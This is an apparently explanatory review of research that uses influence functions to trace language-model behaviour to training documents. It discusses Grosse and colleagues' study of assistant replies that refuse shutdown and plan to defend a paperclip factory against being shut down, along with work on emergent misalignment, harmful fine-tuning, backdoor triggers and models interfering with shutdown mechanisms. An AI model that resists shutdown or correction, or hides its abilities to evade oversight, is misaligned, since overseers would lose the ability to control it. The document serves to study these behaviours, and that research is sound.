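In the third exchange, the user asks for a good plan to produce many paperclips and tells the assistant to think like "a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant's plan starts with building an automated factory, but later steps include defending it against attempts to shut down production and continuing until resources run out.

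For the largest model, the top document is a review of a computer game based on a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the thought experiment, a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The fifth document is an essay that explains this idea. The documents ranked second to fourth are a philosophical argument that people may be living in a simulation, an interview about abolishing suffering, and an essay on machines that become self-aware. Grosse and colleagues chose the self-awareness essay, which ranked fourth with a score of 0.075, as their main illustration. It warns that an AI might hide its abilities until it could protect itself from human intervention.

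According to Grosse, the top 20 documents all resembled posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and a large fraction of them mentioned the paperclip example. The smallest model's top document, with a score of 0.910, consists mainly of the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Other top documents for that model include instructions for configuring a server and a request for dating advice.

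Grosse also mentioned that the assistant did not produce this sort of plan when asked the same question about staplers. An assistant working out how a superintelligent agent would manufacture something should treat staplers and paperclips alike, so the difference suggests that the word "paperclips" evoked a familiar kind of text. This comparison is arguably better evidence for imitation than the ranking, though Grosse gave no numbers for it and it applies to only one of the exchanges.

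### A bargain between two modules

In the fourth exchange, the user presents an invented scenario in which the assistant contains one module for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The helpfulness module proposes giving a very helpful but slightly harmful answer now, in exchange for a very harmless but slightly unhelpful one next time. The assistant rejects the deal and recommends explicit limits on harm.

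The largest model's top document comes from a guide to designing safe AI agents. It describes a cleaning robot that damages the floor while trying a new way to remove stains, and another that might throw out a plant because it has never seen one. Like the model's reply, the document is about stopping an AI from causing harm while it pursues a goal, though it does not mention bargaining. For the smallest model, the document shown shares only the phrase "race to the bottom" with the reply.

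This was also the only one of the four exchanges included in a study of how other people read the documents. Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to review 126 query-document pairs, made up of seven queries with six top documents from each of three model sizes. The workers summarised each document and described its relationship to the query in about a sentence.

Three of the six documents for the largest model's refusal of the bargain were about AI: the safety guide, an article on misconceptions about making AI beneficial, and an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The other three were an account by a paid internet troll, a proposal for trading pollution permits, and a story about a slug that believes it is a snail. The workers suggested that the permit proposal was relevant because both texts discuss trades, and the slug story because some of its characters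 do harm.

The 6.4-billion-parameter model's list began with an article on commercial uses of AI but also included texts on herpes viruses and baby monitors, which the researchers could not connect to the reply. Judging from this query, thematic matches become common only in larger models.

Across all seven queries, the workers found most of the documents relevant. The instructions probably encouraged this by telling them that the excerpts might have influenced the chatbot and that some connections might be subtle. The researchers also didn't mix in random documents, which would have shown how often people find a connection where there is none. One worker, shown JavaScript code that had ranked highly for a word problem about babysitting pay, suggested that the model had linked the dollar signs in the code to the dollars in the problem.

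The word problem also shows how noisy the smallest model's rankings can be. The model's top document for that problem was about a German politician and had a score of 9.924. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the document would have made the solution about 20,000 times more likely.

The researchers dealt with some of this noise by skipping documents whose influence came from only a few tokens. This rule seems to have affected which document they showed for the bargain. The smallest model's highest score, 0.790, went to a text about the Book of Revelation, but their main illustration is the "race to the bottom" document, which ranked second.

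### From shared words to shared themes

Other types of query also show the shift from shared words to shared themes in larger models. For the comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister, all of the smallest model's top 50 documents contained keywords such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies. This comparison is stronger evidence than a single example because it covers the top 50 documents for each model. The trend is weaker for simple facts, where even the smallest model's top documents often contain the information needed for the answer.

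Grosse and colleagues used translation to test whether influence depends on shared words. For each model, they took the ten most influential documents for the English shutdown query, all in English. They translated the query into Korean and Turkish and calculated the influence of the same ten documents on the translations. A document that mattered only because it contained the words "continue existing" should have little influence on a reply in Korean.

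In the smallest model, the English documents had almost no influence on the translated replies, but their influence grew with each increase in model size. In the 52-billion-parameter model, according to Grosse, their influence was as strong on the translations as on the English original. This is striking because the researchers had selected the documents for their high scores on the English query. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, which should have favored English.

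The translations show that influence in the largest model does not depend on spelling, but they do not establish that it depends on a theme as broad as survival. The legal argument about bone marrow could influence the Korean reply because the model represents consent similarly in both languages. Influence across languages also grew with model size for the query about the composition of water, so the effect is not specific to a model's statements about itself.

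As with the inflation query, the abstract matches come mainly from the middle layers. One likely reason is that the lower layers process the input words and the upper layers determine the exact words that come next, leaving the middle layers to process meaning.

The researchers took the 10,000 most influential documents for the statement of goals and ranked them again using only a third of the layers at a time. The top document for the upper third was a management text about organisations that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive", a phrase that also appears in the statement. The top document for the middle third was the essay about the coffee robot, which also ranked first when all layers were used. The top document for the lower third was a futurist text containing the word "superintelligent".

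The contrast is less clear than the researchers suggest, because the futurist piece also describes an AI that replaces the rulers it was supposed to protect. Influence in the middle layers also does not guarantee a thematic match. For most role-playing queries, the influence was in the middle layers in the smallest model too, but the most influential documents only shared words with the replies. A model apparently has to be large enough to form abstract representations before its middle layers can produce thematic matches.

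### The argument for imitation

Grosse and colleagues use these rankings to judge what kind of process produced the three replies in which the assistant played a misaligned AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Their search for copied text found no nearly identical sentences, so the assistant was probably not reciting.
2. For the largest model, the top documents include stories in which machines behave like people and articles that describe how a dangerous AI would behave. These are examples and descriptions of the behaviour in the replies.
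3. The researchers saw no texts about complex plans, which might have ranked highly if the assistant had been planning.
4. Imitation can explain the replies without any ability to plan, so there is no need to assume such an ability.

The proposed form of imitation is general. The desert passage suggests that the model can apply a survival instinct from a story about a human to an AI character. This places the assistant between a stochastic parrot and a detailed simulation of a character.

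"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" describes its results as "weak evidence" against sophisticated planning, which it cannot rule out, but also says that they "strongly support" imitation. Its list of main findings attributes the behaviour to imitation "rather than sophisticated planning", without the caveat about weak evidence. The two judgements are compatible only if a model can both imitate and plan. Strong evidence that a model drew on stories about AI would not show how much it reasoned with what it had learned.

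### Why the evidence against planning is weak

The absence of texts about complex plans from the top of the ranking is only weak evidence that the model did not use a general ability to plan, because that ability could come from too many documents for any one to stand out. Stories about lonely computers are much rarer, so each has a better chance of ranking at the top. The ranking would look much the same whether the model had only imitated such stories or had also used a general ability to plan.

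Influence functions are also likely to miss the formation of the circuits that planning would depend on. An influence ranking can therefore provide evidence for imitation much more easily than for planning, regardless of which one the model is doing.

The paperclip query is the best of the three for this purpose because the reply is a plan. If the model had assembled the plan from general knowledge of manufacturing, texts about factories or supply chains might have ranked highly. None of the top five is such a text, which somewhat favours imitation. But the prompt asks for the plan of a superintelligent agent, so even a capable planner would need to draw on writing about such agents.

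Few documents are available for judging the argument. The published rankings contain ten documents for the shutdown reply and five for the paperclip plan. For the statement of goals, the paper shows one document from the full ranking and three from the separate layer rankings. The scan covered only part of the pretraining data, so the researchers expect that it missed some documents with more influence. Influence is also spread so widely that removing the text about Hal from the training data would probably change little. Even removing every story about AI would leave influential documents on other subjects, such as the one about the man in the desert.

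The assistant that wrote the replies was also based on a larger model than any of the four that Grosse and colleagues analysed. They are unsure how far their conclusions apply to that model, because the influential documents vary so much with model size. If matches keep becoming more abstract as models grow, the larger model's top documents might have been even harder to recognise as relevant.

### Whether the theme caused the score

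A reader who knows that the reply is about survival will tend to see survival in the documents. For example, the account of chronic illness ends with the writer saying that they always make it through, which fits the theme. But in a passage written in the voice of their depression, the writer also asks whether they could "just stop breathing", which is closer to the opposite of the assistant's wish. The gradient might have matched the theme of survival, the first-person complaints, the dialogue form or something that no reader would notice.

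Breaking down the desert passage's influence by token gives some support to the survival reading. The simple breakdown highlighted uninformative words such as "he" and "well", but the erasure method identified "monster" and "anything to drink" as influential predictions, and both concern the danger the man is in.

Editing the documents would be a better test. Researchers could replace Hal with a human crew member to see whether the score depends on the machine, or let the man in the desert welcome death to see whether it depends on the survival instinct, while leaving most of the wording unchanged. If the score stayed the same, it would not depend on the element they changed. Grosse and colleagues ran experiments of this sort on short factual sentences and recommend them for studying other behaviour, but did not report any for the shutdown reply. The experiments take little compute, because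 each edited text needs only one new gradient and no new scan of the training data.

The scores also lack a comparison with the opposite answer. A document that raises the probability of refusing shutdown might raise the probability of accepting it even more, because it makes conversations about shutdown more likely in general. To find documents that favour refusal specifically, researchers could replace the log-probability of the reply with a difference:

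$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt}; \theta) - \log p(\text{acceptance} \mid \text{prompt}; \theta).$$

Because influence is linear, a document's score for this difference is its score for the refusal minus its score for the acceptance. If the Hal scene scored 0.05 for refusal and 0.06 for acceptance, it would slightly favour acceptance, despite its high rank for the refusal. The published scores are not enough to determine which response the scene favours.

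A single reply is also weak evidence of a general tendency. *Concept Influence* warns that attribution from single examples can bias the results, and recommends tracing a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait as a whole. For self-preservation, the equivalent would be to combine many differently worded refusals. A document about jihadists that ranks highly because it matches the phrase "depends on the continuation of" would then rank lower, while documents that matter for their theme should still rank highly.

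### Newer work on self-preservation and personas

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the shutdown analysis on a current assistant. Researchers still study the behaviour, but mostly by testing what models do. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes recent tests in which some advanced models with tool access interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. In the paper's own experiments, a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing KEEP does not show that the model is motivated or intends to preserve itself.

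The documents that influenced the 2023 reply are a poor guide to why a newer model would interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In the 2023 reply, the model declared a love of life, much like a character in a story, so imitation is an obvious candidate explanation. A model that disables a shutdown mechanism while working might instead have learned to remove obstacles.

The closest recent work on pretraining documents and an assistant's character is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026). They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned four open models, with about 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterward, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions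 were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on good advice.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for persona features, directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. They compared the activations of the harmful and harmless versions of each model and selected features that the bad advice had strengthened. To test whether a feature affected behaviour, they added it to the activations of a harmless model. Adding one feature, associated with attempts to turn an assistant "evil" or "uncensored", made 62% of a model's answers misaligned. Adding randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

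To find related pretraining text, researchers ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that caused misalignment. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agency recurred in the top documents. This resembles the 2023 finding that stories about machines and articles on dangerous AI rank highly in influence on an assistant's misaligned replies.

The method, however, is not an influence function, and a document can strongly activate a feature without having helped to create it. The companies behind the models had not disclosed their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched an open collection instead. Some of the documents they found may never have been in the models' training data.

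The researchers also fine-tuned models on the documents they found. The human-written texts did not reliably make the models misaligned. Fine-tuning did change behaviour when a language model first turned the same content into instructions and responses, even in models other than the one used to find the texts. They conclude that a relevant theme is not enough, and that the structure of the responses or the style of machine-written text also matters.

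This makes it harder to infer a document's effect from its theme alone. It does not refute the 2023 rankings, because fine-tuning a finished model on a set of stories is different from including similar stories throughout pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides a more direct test by pretraining models on different amounts of text about misaligned AI and comparing their behaviour.

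## Tests of influence scores against retraining and known answers

Researchers can test influence scores in three ways, and scores that do well on one test can do badly on another. The easiest test to pass compares the scores with the PBRF, the small adjustment to a finished model that the influence formula describes, and EK-FAC does fairly well on it. A harder test is to remove the highest-scoring documents and retrain the model, which should change its behaviour more than removing other documents does. Researchers can also label the documents that have some property, such as using a particular grammar rule, and check whether those documents rank highly.

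### Retraining without influential fine-tuning examples

Ruis and colleagues ran retraining tests to justify using EK-FAC. They fine-tuned a model, scored every fine-tuning example for its influence on 50 test items, removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining examples. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples chosen at random or with TracIn, which in this set-up amounts to the plain dot product of the gradients. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times with the data in different orders.

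One test used GPT-2 and Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so higher is worse. The other two tests used a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model and measured its share of correct answers on DROP and RACE. DROP questions are about a passage and may require counting or subtraction, while RACE uses multiple-choice questions from reading exams.

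| Test | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2 (perplexity) | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP (accuracy) | 1,000 of 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP (accuracy) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE (accuracy) | 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest hurt the model more than random removal in every comparison. EK-FAC's advantage over TracIn, which has no curvature correction, is less consistent. On Wikitext-2, removing EK-FAC's choices raised the loss, relative to random removal, about three times as much as removing TracIn's. On DROP, TracIn did as well as EK-FAC when the researchers removed 1,000 examples. When they removed 2,000, TracIn's choices lowered the score by 14 points and EK-FAC's by 19, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned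 for three passes over the data on Wikitext-2 but only one on DROP and RACE, and they suggest that curvature matters more the longer a model trains.

These results look much better than the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found between influence scores and retraining, but the test is easier. Bae and colleagues removed one example at a time and tested whether its score predicted the size of the change. Here, removing the top-scoring group only has to have a larger effect than removing a random group of the same size. Errors in individual scores partly cancel in a group of 2,000, and removing that many examples has an effect large enough to distinguish from the randomness of training.

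All three tests removed fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. The model had recently seen at most 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and the researchers removed up to a quarter of them at once. A pretraining document is one of billions, many of which teach the same thing, and the model may have seen it long before training ended. The tests also measured average performance on 50 items, while the pretraining study interprets a separate ranking for each completion. Ruis and colleagues would like to see the same experiment on part of the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model, but call it "incredibly computationally expensive".

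### Poor results on harmful examples and backdoors

Other researchers have found that influence scores fail even on small fine-tuning sets. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion parameters each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

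The clearest test used 20 examples of harmful instructions and answers, mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with about 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone. The scores should therefore have ranked the harmful examples as the most influential on a harmful reply.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful at least 92% of the time under every method. With 230 harmless examples, two of the three influence methods ranked a harmful example first less than 1% of the time, and the third did so 7% of the time. Picking an example at random would have found a harmful one 8% of the time. For one reply about insider trading, the top-ranked examples were about recycling paper and linear regression.

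A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, ranked a harmful example first 98% of the time, but its top 20 for Llama 2 included only about half of the harmful examples. It also beat the influence methods at matching replies to examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes a model misbehave. However, this kind of test favours methods that look for resemblance, because Li and colleagues counted an example as influential if it belonged to the same category as the reply. Comparing representations could miss text that taught a behaviour but doesn't resemble it.

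Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure:

- **Approximation errors.** They argue that damping makes the inverse curvature of a large model almost the same in every direction, so the correction does little. In their tests, methods with and without it often gave similar results.
- **Uncertain convergence.** The formula assumes that training has settled, but the accuracy of the scores moved up and down as fine-tuning continued.
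- **The definition itself.** Influence functions start from changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, yet only one of them undid its safety training.

They consider the third reason the most fundamental, but their experiment does not support it well. An influence score depends on both the direction and the distance the parameters move, so two movements of equal length can have opposite effects on a reply. The experiment shows that distance is a poor measure of behaviour, but influence scores could still be accurate.

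The first reason depends on the method. Li and colleagues tested LiSSA and DataInf, a fast approximation designed for LoRA, but not EK-FAC. Their argument also requires the damping to be large compared with the curvature in the directions that matter. Having no curvature in most directions is not enough, because training gradients lie mainly in the directions with curvature. For Anthropic's 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC and the dot product ranked clearly different documents highest, so the curvature correction affected the rankings. Li and colleagues' results still show that influence scores can miss rare causes, since twenty examples changed the model completely and the scores could not distinguish them from 230 others.

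### Grammar rules and facts with a known source

Two studies from late 2026 tested influence scores on small language models trained from scratch, so the researchers could control the pretraining data. *Under the Influence* used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

The researchers chose a property, such as the use of words like "himself", and trained one model on all the training text and another on only the sentences without that property. If the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself" and the second did not, the first had presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences. They kept only such cases and checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores had the property.

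The tests covered four kinds of grammar, along with facts such as the capital of Poland. For the largest training set, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on reflexives (words such as "himself") from 75% to 50%, the level of guessing, and on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, from 86% to 54%. Facts were much harder to isolate. Removing their supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, and only 52 facts in one collection of text and 261 in another met the condition.

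With the best method, the share of relevant sentences in the top ten was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 50% for two other kinds of grammar, 30% for reflexives and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC, EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, did best on all four kinds of grammar. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and the plain dot product was the weakest throughout. A keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexives every time, far more often than any influence method.

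These figures come from ranking sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. Ranking by influence on the correct version alone gave similar results for facts and two kinds of grammar, but the comparison with the incorrect version was essential for reflexives and negation. Both main studies scored only the completion the model produced, so their rankings, including the one for the shutdown reply, lack this comparison.

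Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the property without having it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to a male subject. Counting only exact matches therefore makes the scores look worse than they are. However, the researchers identified these partial matches after seeing the rankings, and it is easier to find a connection in a sentence that has already ranked highly.

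*Under the Influence* includes an appendix that raises a problem for both main studies, which used query batching and had each found that compressing the query gradients caused little error. The appendix compared query batching with two other ways of applying K-FAC or EK-FAC. Its rank correlations with them were only 0.20 to 0.75, although the other two agreed closely with each other. The comparison used 16 pairs of sentences for each kind of grammar, and the other two methods also compress gradients. Query batching found almost as many relevant sentences in its top ten, trailing the best method by at most 6 percentage points. The top of a ranking may therefore be more reliable than the order of the documents below it, which matters for Ruis and colleagues' study because it computed correlations across 5 million documents.

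### Retraining without influential pretraining sentences

*Under the Influence* removed sentences according to their grammar or content, so its retraining runs show what the models learned from but do not directly test the influence scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed the sentences ranked highest by influence and retrained from scratch. This is the most direct test of influence scores on pretraining data in either study, although the models had only 67 million parameters.

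The researchers studied how models learn a rule about a grammatical construction from sentences that do not contain that construction. For each of 15 rules, they used EK-FAC to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on the model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. They used hand-written filters to set aside sentences that contained the construction, although the filters for some rules caught it only when it used words from the test. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training text, and retrained the model.

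For comparison, they removed 60,000 other sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words, or the 60,000 that shared the most vocabulary with the test sentences. They tested the retrained models on sentences they had not used to compute the scores, which Ruis and colleagues did not do in their retraining tests.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched sentences for all 15 rules and all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, and on other rules by 0.3. Removing sentences with similar vocabulary usually had little effect, so shared vocabulary cannot explain the result.

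For phrases such as "more than 5 forks", the original models scored 75%. Surprisingly, removing 60,000 sentences that contained a similar comparison left accuracy at 71%, while removing 60,000 influential sentences that the filter had not caught lowered it to 40%. This may be partly because the models could still learn the rule from the remaining direct examples, since the corpus contained many more than the 60,000 removed.

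Accuracy of 40% on a choice between two sentences is worse than guessing. For one rule about reflexives, accuracy fell to 6%, so the retrained models consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for rules the models had barely learned, removing sentences may only have shifted a preference for the particular sentence patterns in the test. The largest losses were mostly on such rules, but accuracy also fell on rules the models had learned well. On agreement between words such as "this" and their nouns, it dropped from 94% to 86%, although some of the sentences removed for this rule contained the construction being tested, such as "those products".

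The result is good evidence that EK-FAC can find pretraining text that matters, including text with no obvious connection to the behaviour, but it does not show that the scores predict how much each sentence matters. The set-up differs from the main studies in two ways that probably make the task easier. The models had already trained on the whole corpus at least 14 times when the researchers computed the scores, and the calculation included the attention layers, which both main studies left out.

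The experiment required 275 training runs and about 5,700 hours on H100 processors, for models almost 800 times smaller than Anthropic's largest.

### Relevance and cause in the earlier studies

*Under the Influence* says that earlier work on pretraining data, including Ruis and colleagues' study, did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents had the properties relevant to the model's behaviour. This is too strong a claim about Ruis and colleagues, who searched the top documents for answers, found 20 that explain or carry out a slope calculation, and used control questions to rule out shared vocabulary.

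The criticism is fair in a narrower sense. Ruis and colleagues looked for slope instructions among the top documents but did not report how many the whole sample contained. Finding 20 near the top would be impressive if the sample contained 30, but if it contained 3,000, most would have ranked low, and the 20 might have ranked high for another reason, such as their layout. *Under the Influence* avoids this uncertainty by labelling every sentence in advance.

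Ruis and colleagues also did not test whether the models needed these documents. Only an experiment can establish that a model learned slopes from a document, even if the document explains them. The shutdown reply also needs such a test, and the evidence of relevance there is weaker still because it rests on readers' judgements of a few texts. Researchers could adapt Dai and colleagues' design by removing the most influential stories and essays from one copy of the training data and an equal number of similar texts from another, then comparing how often the two retrained models refuse to be shut down.

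### Word order as a prediction

Researchers can also test influence scores by using them to predict something that nobody has yet observed. Grosse and colleagues noticed that when a model completed "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", the most influential documents consistently mentioned the first president before Washington's name. Texts that gave the name first seemed not to help.

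The researchers wrote sentences about things that do not exist and calculated the influence each would have if it were added to the training data. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", completed by "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that gave the office first and the name second had high influence, even when reworded. Without the name, influence fell to nearly zero.

When the name came before the office, influence fell sharply but did not disappear. The score stayed the same when the researchers deleted the office from these reversed sentences, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. A sentence stating that Zorald Pfaff was the first president would make "Zorald Pfaff" slightly more likely, but would not teach the model to connect the office with the name. The researchers found the same result with an invented substance, "gleem".

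Translation showed a similar effect. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential documents had English text followed by Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, although in their printed example influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English contributed little when it came second.

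They suggest that this happens because a model processes the words it has read from the lower layers upwards, but forms its detailed prediction in the upper layers. Learning to predict the office after reading "Zorald Pfaff" would therefore change one set of parameters, while predicting "Zorald Pfaff" depends on another.

If the scores are right, a model trained on a fact in one order should fail when asked for it in the reverse order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested this independently at about the same time in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They invented 30 facts for each order, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", wrote 30 versions of each fact, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

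| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Larger models, other model families and more training data did not help. After training on sentences with the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than another name from the same training set. This closely matches the influence results. It is expected if a reversed sentence only makes the name itself more familiar, since training would have made the other names more familiar too.

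The agreement is impressive because the two groups used different methods and models. But Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on a small set of facts, which is close to the small adjustment that influence scores describe. Pretraining could work differently, and Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through processes that influence functions cannot capture. There is some evidence that the curse affects pretraining too. Berglund and colleagues cite a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that found it in models trained from scratch. In their own tests, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They call the GPT-4 result tentative because they did not know what was in the model's training data.

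Later work has narrowed the claim. The failure applies to facts learned in training, since a model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily work out that B is A. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces the problem partly to the training objective. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changed that objective by training models on both the original text and a version with the word order reversed but names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models recalled facts in reverse far better than models trained in the usual way. The documents already contained the information, so a low influence score for a reversed sentence reflects how the model was trained as well as what the sentence contains.

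### Stating a fact and making it more likely

A document can therefore state a fact clearly and have almost no influence on the model's answer. This problem recurs in studies of fact tracing, which look for the training text behind a factual answer. *Under the Influence* reports that Chang and colleagues (2025) found their own method, TrackStar, worse than a keyword search at retrieving texts that state a given fact. Dai and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that highly influential texts may not state the fact.

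The two methods measure different things. Whether a text states a fact depends on its meaning, regardless of what any model has learned, but its influence depends on how training on it would change a particular model. If the model has already seen thousands of sentences saying that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, training on another would change it little.

Texts that do not state a fact can still raise its probability. For example, a model becomes more likely to name Warsaw as the capital of Poland after training on any text that makes "Warsaw" more likely in general, or on text that teaches it to expect a city after "the capital of". In *Under the Influence*, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some sentences contained the phrase "capital of" with a different country or none.

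Some of these rankings reflect the method, because the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But the retraining runs suggest that general familiarity with a name has a real effect. The full model got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, while a model trained without sentences about Warsaw correctly chose Prague, apparently because Warsaw had become a less likely answer.

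For many factual questions, Ruis and colleagues did not find the answer among the top 500 documents. The scores may still be right, because documents that never state a fact may have done more to raise its probability. For the same reason, the absence of a sum such as "92 − 23 = 69" from the top documents is weaker evidence against recall than it first appears. The instructions for calculating a slope that ranked near the top are more informative, because they are direct evidence of what influenced the answer.

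## How the studies treat fine-tuning

Each retraining test removed data from one stage of training and measured the model at the end of that stage. An assistant goes through at least one more stage after pretraining, so a pretraining document can affect its replies only through whatever effect remains after fine-tuning. Neither main study calculates how fine-tuning changes that effect, and they omit it in different ways because they take different parts of the calculation from the fine-tuned model.

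### Which model supplies each part

| Part of the calculation | Grosse and colleagues | Ruis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the completion | A fine-tuned assistant, larger than any model analysed | The model after supervised fine-tuning |
| Query gradient | Base models (810 million to 52 billion parameters) | The model after supervised fine-tuning |
| Curvature | The same base models | The base model |
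| Document gradients | The same base models | The base model |

The first column applies to queries taken from conversations with the assistant, such as the shutdown reply. Grosse and colleagues gave the base model each of these exchanges in full, as text with the speakers labelled. Their scores therefore estimate how a document affects the chance that a base model would continue the transcript with the assistant's reply.

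Ruis and colleagues used fine-tuned models for the completions because those models follow instructions much better. Cohere trained the 35-billion-parameter model further after supervised fine-tuning before releasing it to the public, so the models in the study were not quite finished assistants.

### The derivative of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning acts as a function $F$ that turns the parameters of a base model, $\theta^s$, into the parameters of an assistant, $\theta^a$. Suppose one more copy of a document would have shifted the base parameters by a small amount $\delta$. With the same fine-tuning data and settings, the assistant's parameters would then shift by about $M\delta$, where $M$ is the derivative of $F$ at $\theta^s$. The document's score for the assistant is

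$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^a)^\top\, M\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^s).$$

This is the basic influence formula with two changes. $M$ converts the shift in the base model into a shift in the assistant, and the query gradient is computed on the assistant. Like the curvature matrix, $M$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too big to write out for a large model.

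Ruis and colleagues in effect set $M$ to the identity matrix, so every shift reaches the assistant unchanged. They describe this as assuming that the EK-FAC for the fine-tuning phase is the identity. Under this assumption, combining gradients from two different sets of parameters is correct. The assumption would hold exactly if fine-tuning added the same numbers to the parameters whatever their starting values.

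Grosse and colleagues don't need this assumption, because they only measure the log-probability under the base model. They could not have added $M$ for the assistant that wrote the replies, because that assistant was based on a larger model, and a shift in the parameters of a 52-billion-parameter model has no counterpart in a model of another size.

The earlier example with two parameters shows that $M$ can change which document ranks first. Per unit of $\epsilon$, document A shifts the parameters by (0.5, 0) and document B by (0, 2). With a query gradient of (1, 1), their scores are 0.5 and 2, so B ranks first. If fine-tuning keeps all of a shift in the first direction but only a tenth of a shift in the second, B's shift becomes (0, 0.2) and its score falls to 0.2. A's score stays at 0.5, so A now ranks first.

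If fine-tuning kept only a tenth of each shift, the scores would be 0.05 and 0.2, and B would still rank first. Fine-tuning therefore preserves a ranking if it weakens every direction equally, but makes the ranking unreliable if it weakens some directions much more than others.

Fine-tuning could weaken the influence of some pretraining documents more than that of others. Pretraining constrains document B's direction only loosely, but the fine-tuning data might constrain it tightly. For example, many fine-tuning conversations about the assistant's nature and goals would constrain the directions that affect its self-descriptions. Setting $M$ to the identity would then exaggerate the influence of pretraining documents on those self-descriptions.

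Pretraining can also change what a model learns from later training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, pretrained two 86-million-parameter models without arithmetic, one on code and one on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. A calculation that assumes every shift from pretraining carries through later training unchanged cannot represent this kind of effect.

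### Two questions about one completion

Grosse and colleagues examine only why the base model could produce a completion at all, not why the assistant chose it over the alternatives. They call the completions available to the base model its "initial repertoire".

If the shutdown refusal has a log-probability of −60 nats under a base model and −20 under the assistant made from it, fine-tuning has added 40 nats, which multiplies the reply's probability by more than $10^{17}$. Scores computed on the base model estimate only small changes around −60, so they do not measure that increase.

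Suppose also that a reply accepting the shutdown has a log-probability of −55 under the base model and −30 under the assistant. Acceptance is then more likely than refusal by 5 nats under the base model but less likely by 10 nats under the assistant, so fine-tuning reversed which reply is more likely. The base-model ranking for the refusal would be the same if fine-tuning had instead made the refusal less likely, even if the resulting assistant always agreed to be shut down.

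The first question still matters because preference training and reinforcement learning usually work on replies that the model itself generates, so they can strengthen a kind of reply only if it sometimes appears. A particular reply at −60 nats has a probability of about one in $10^{26}$, so sampling would in practice never produce it, but a base model could refuse in many other wordings.

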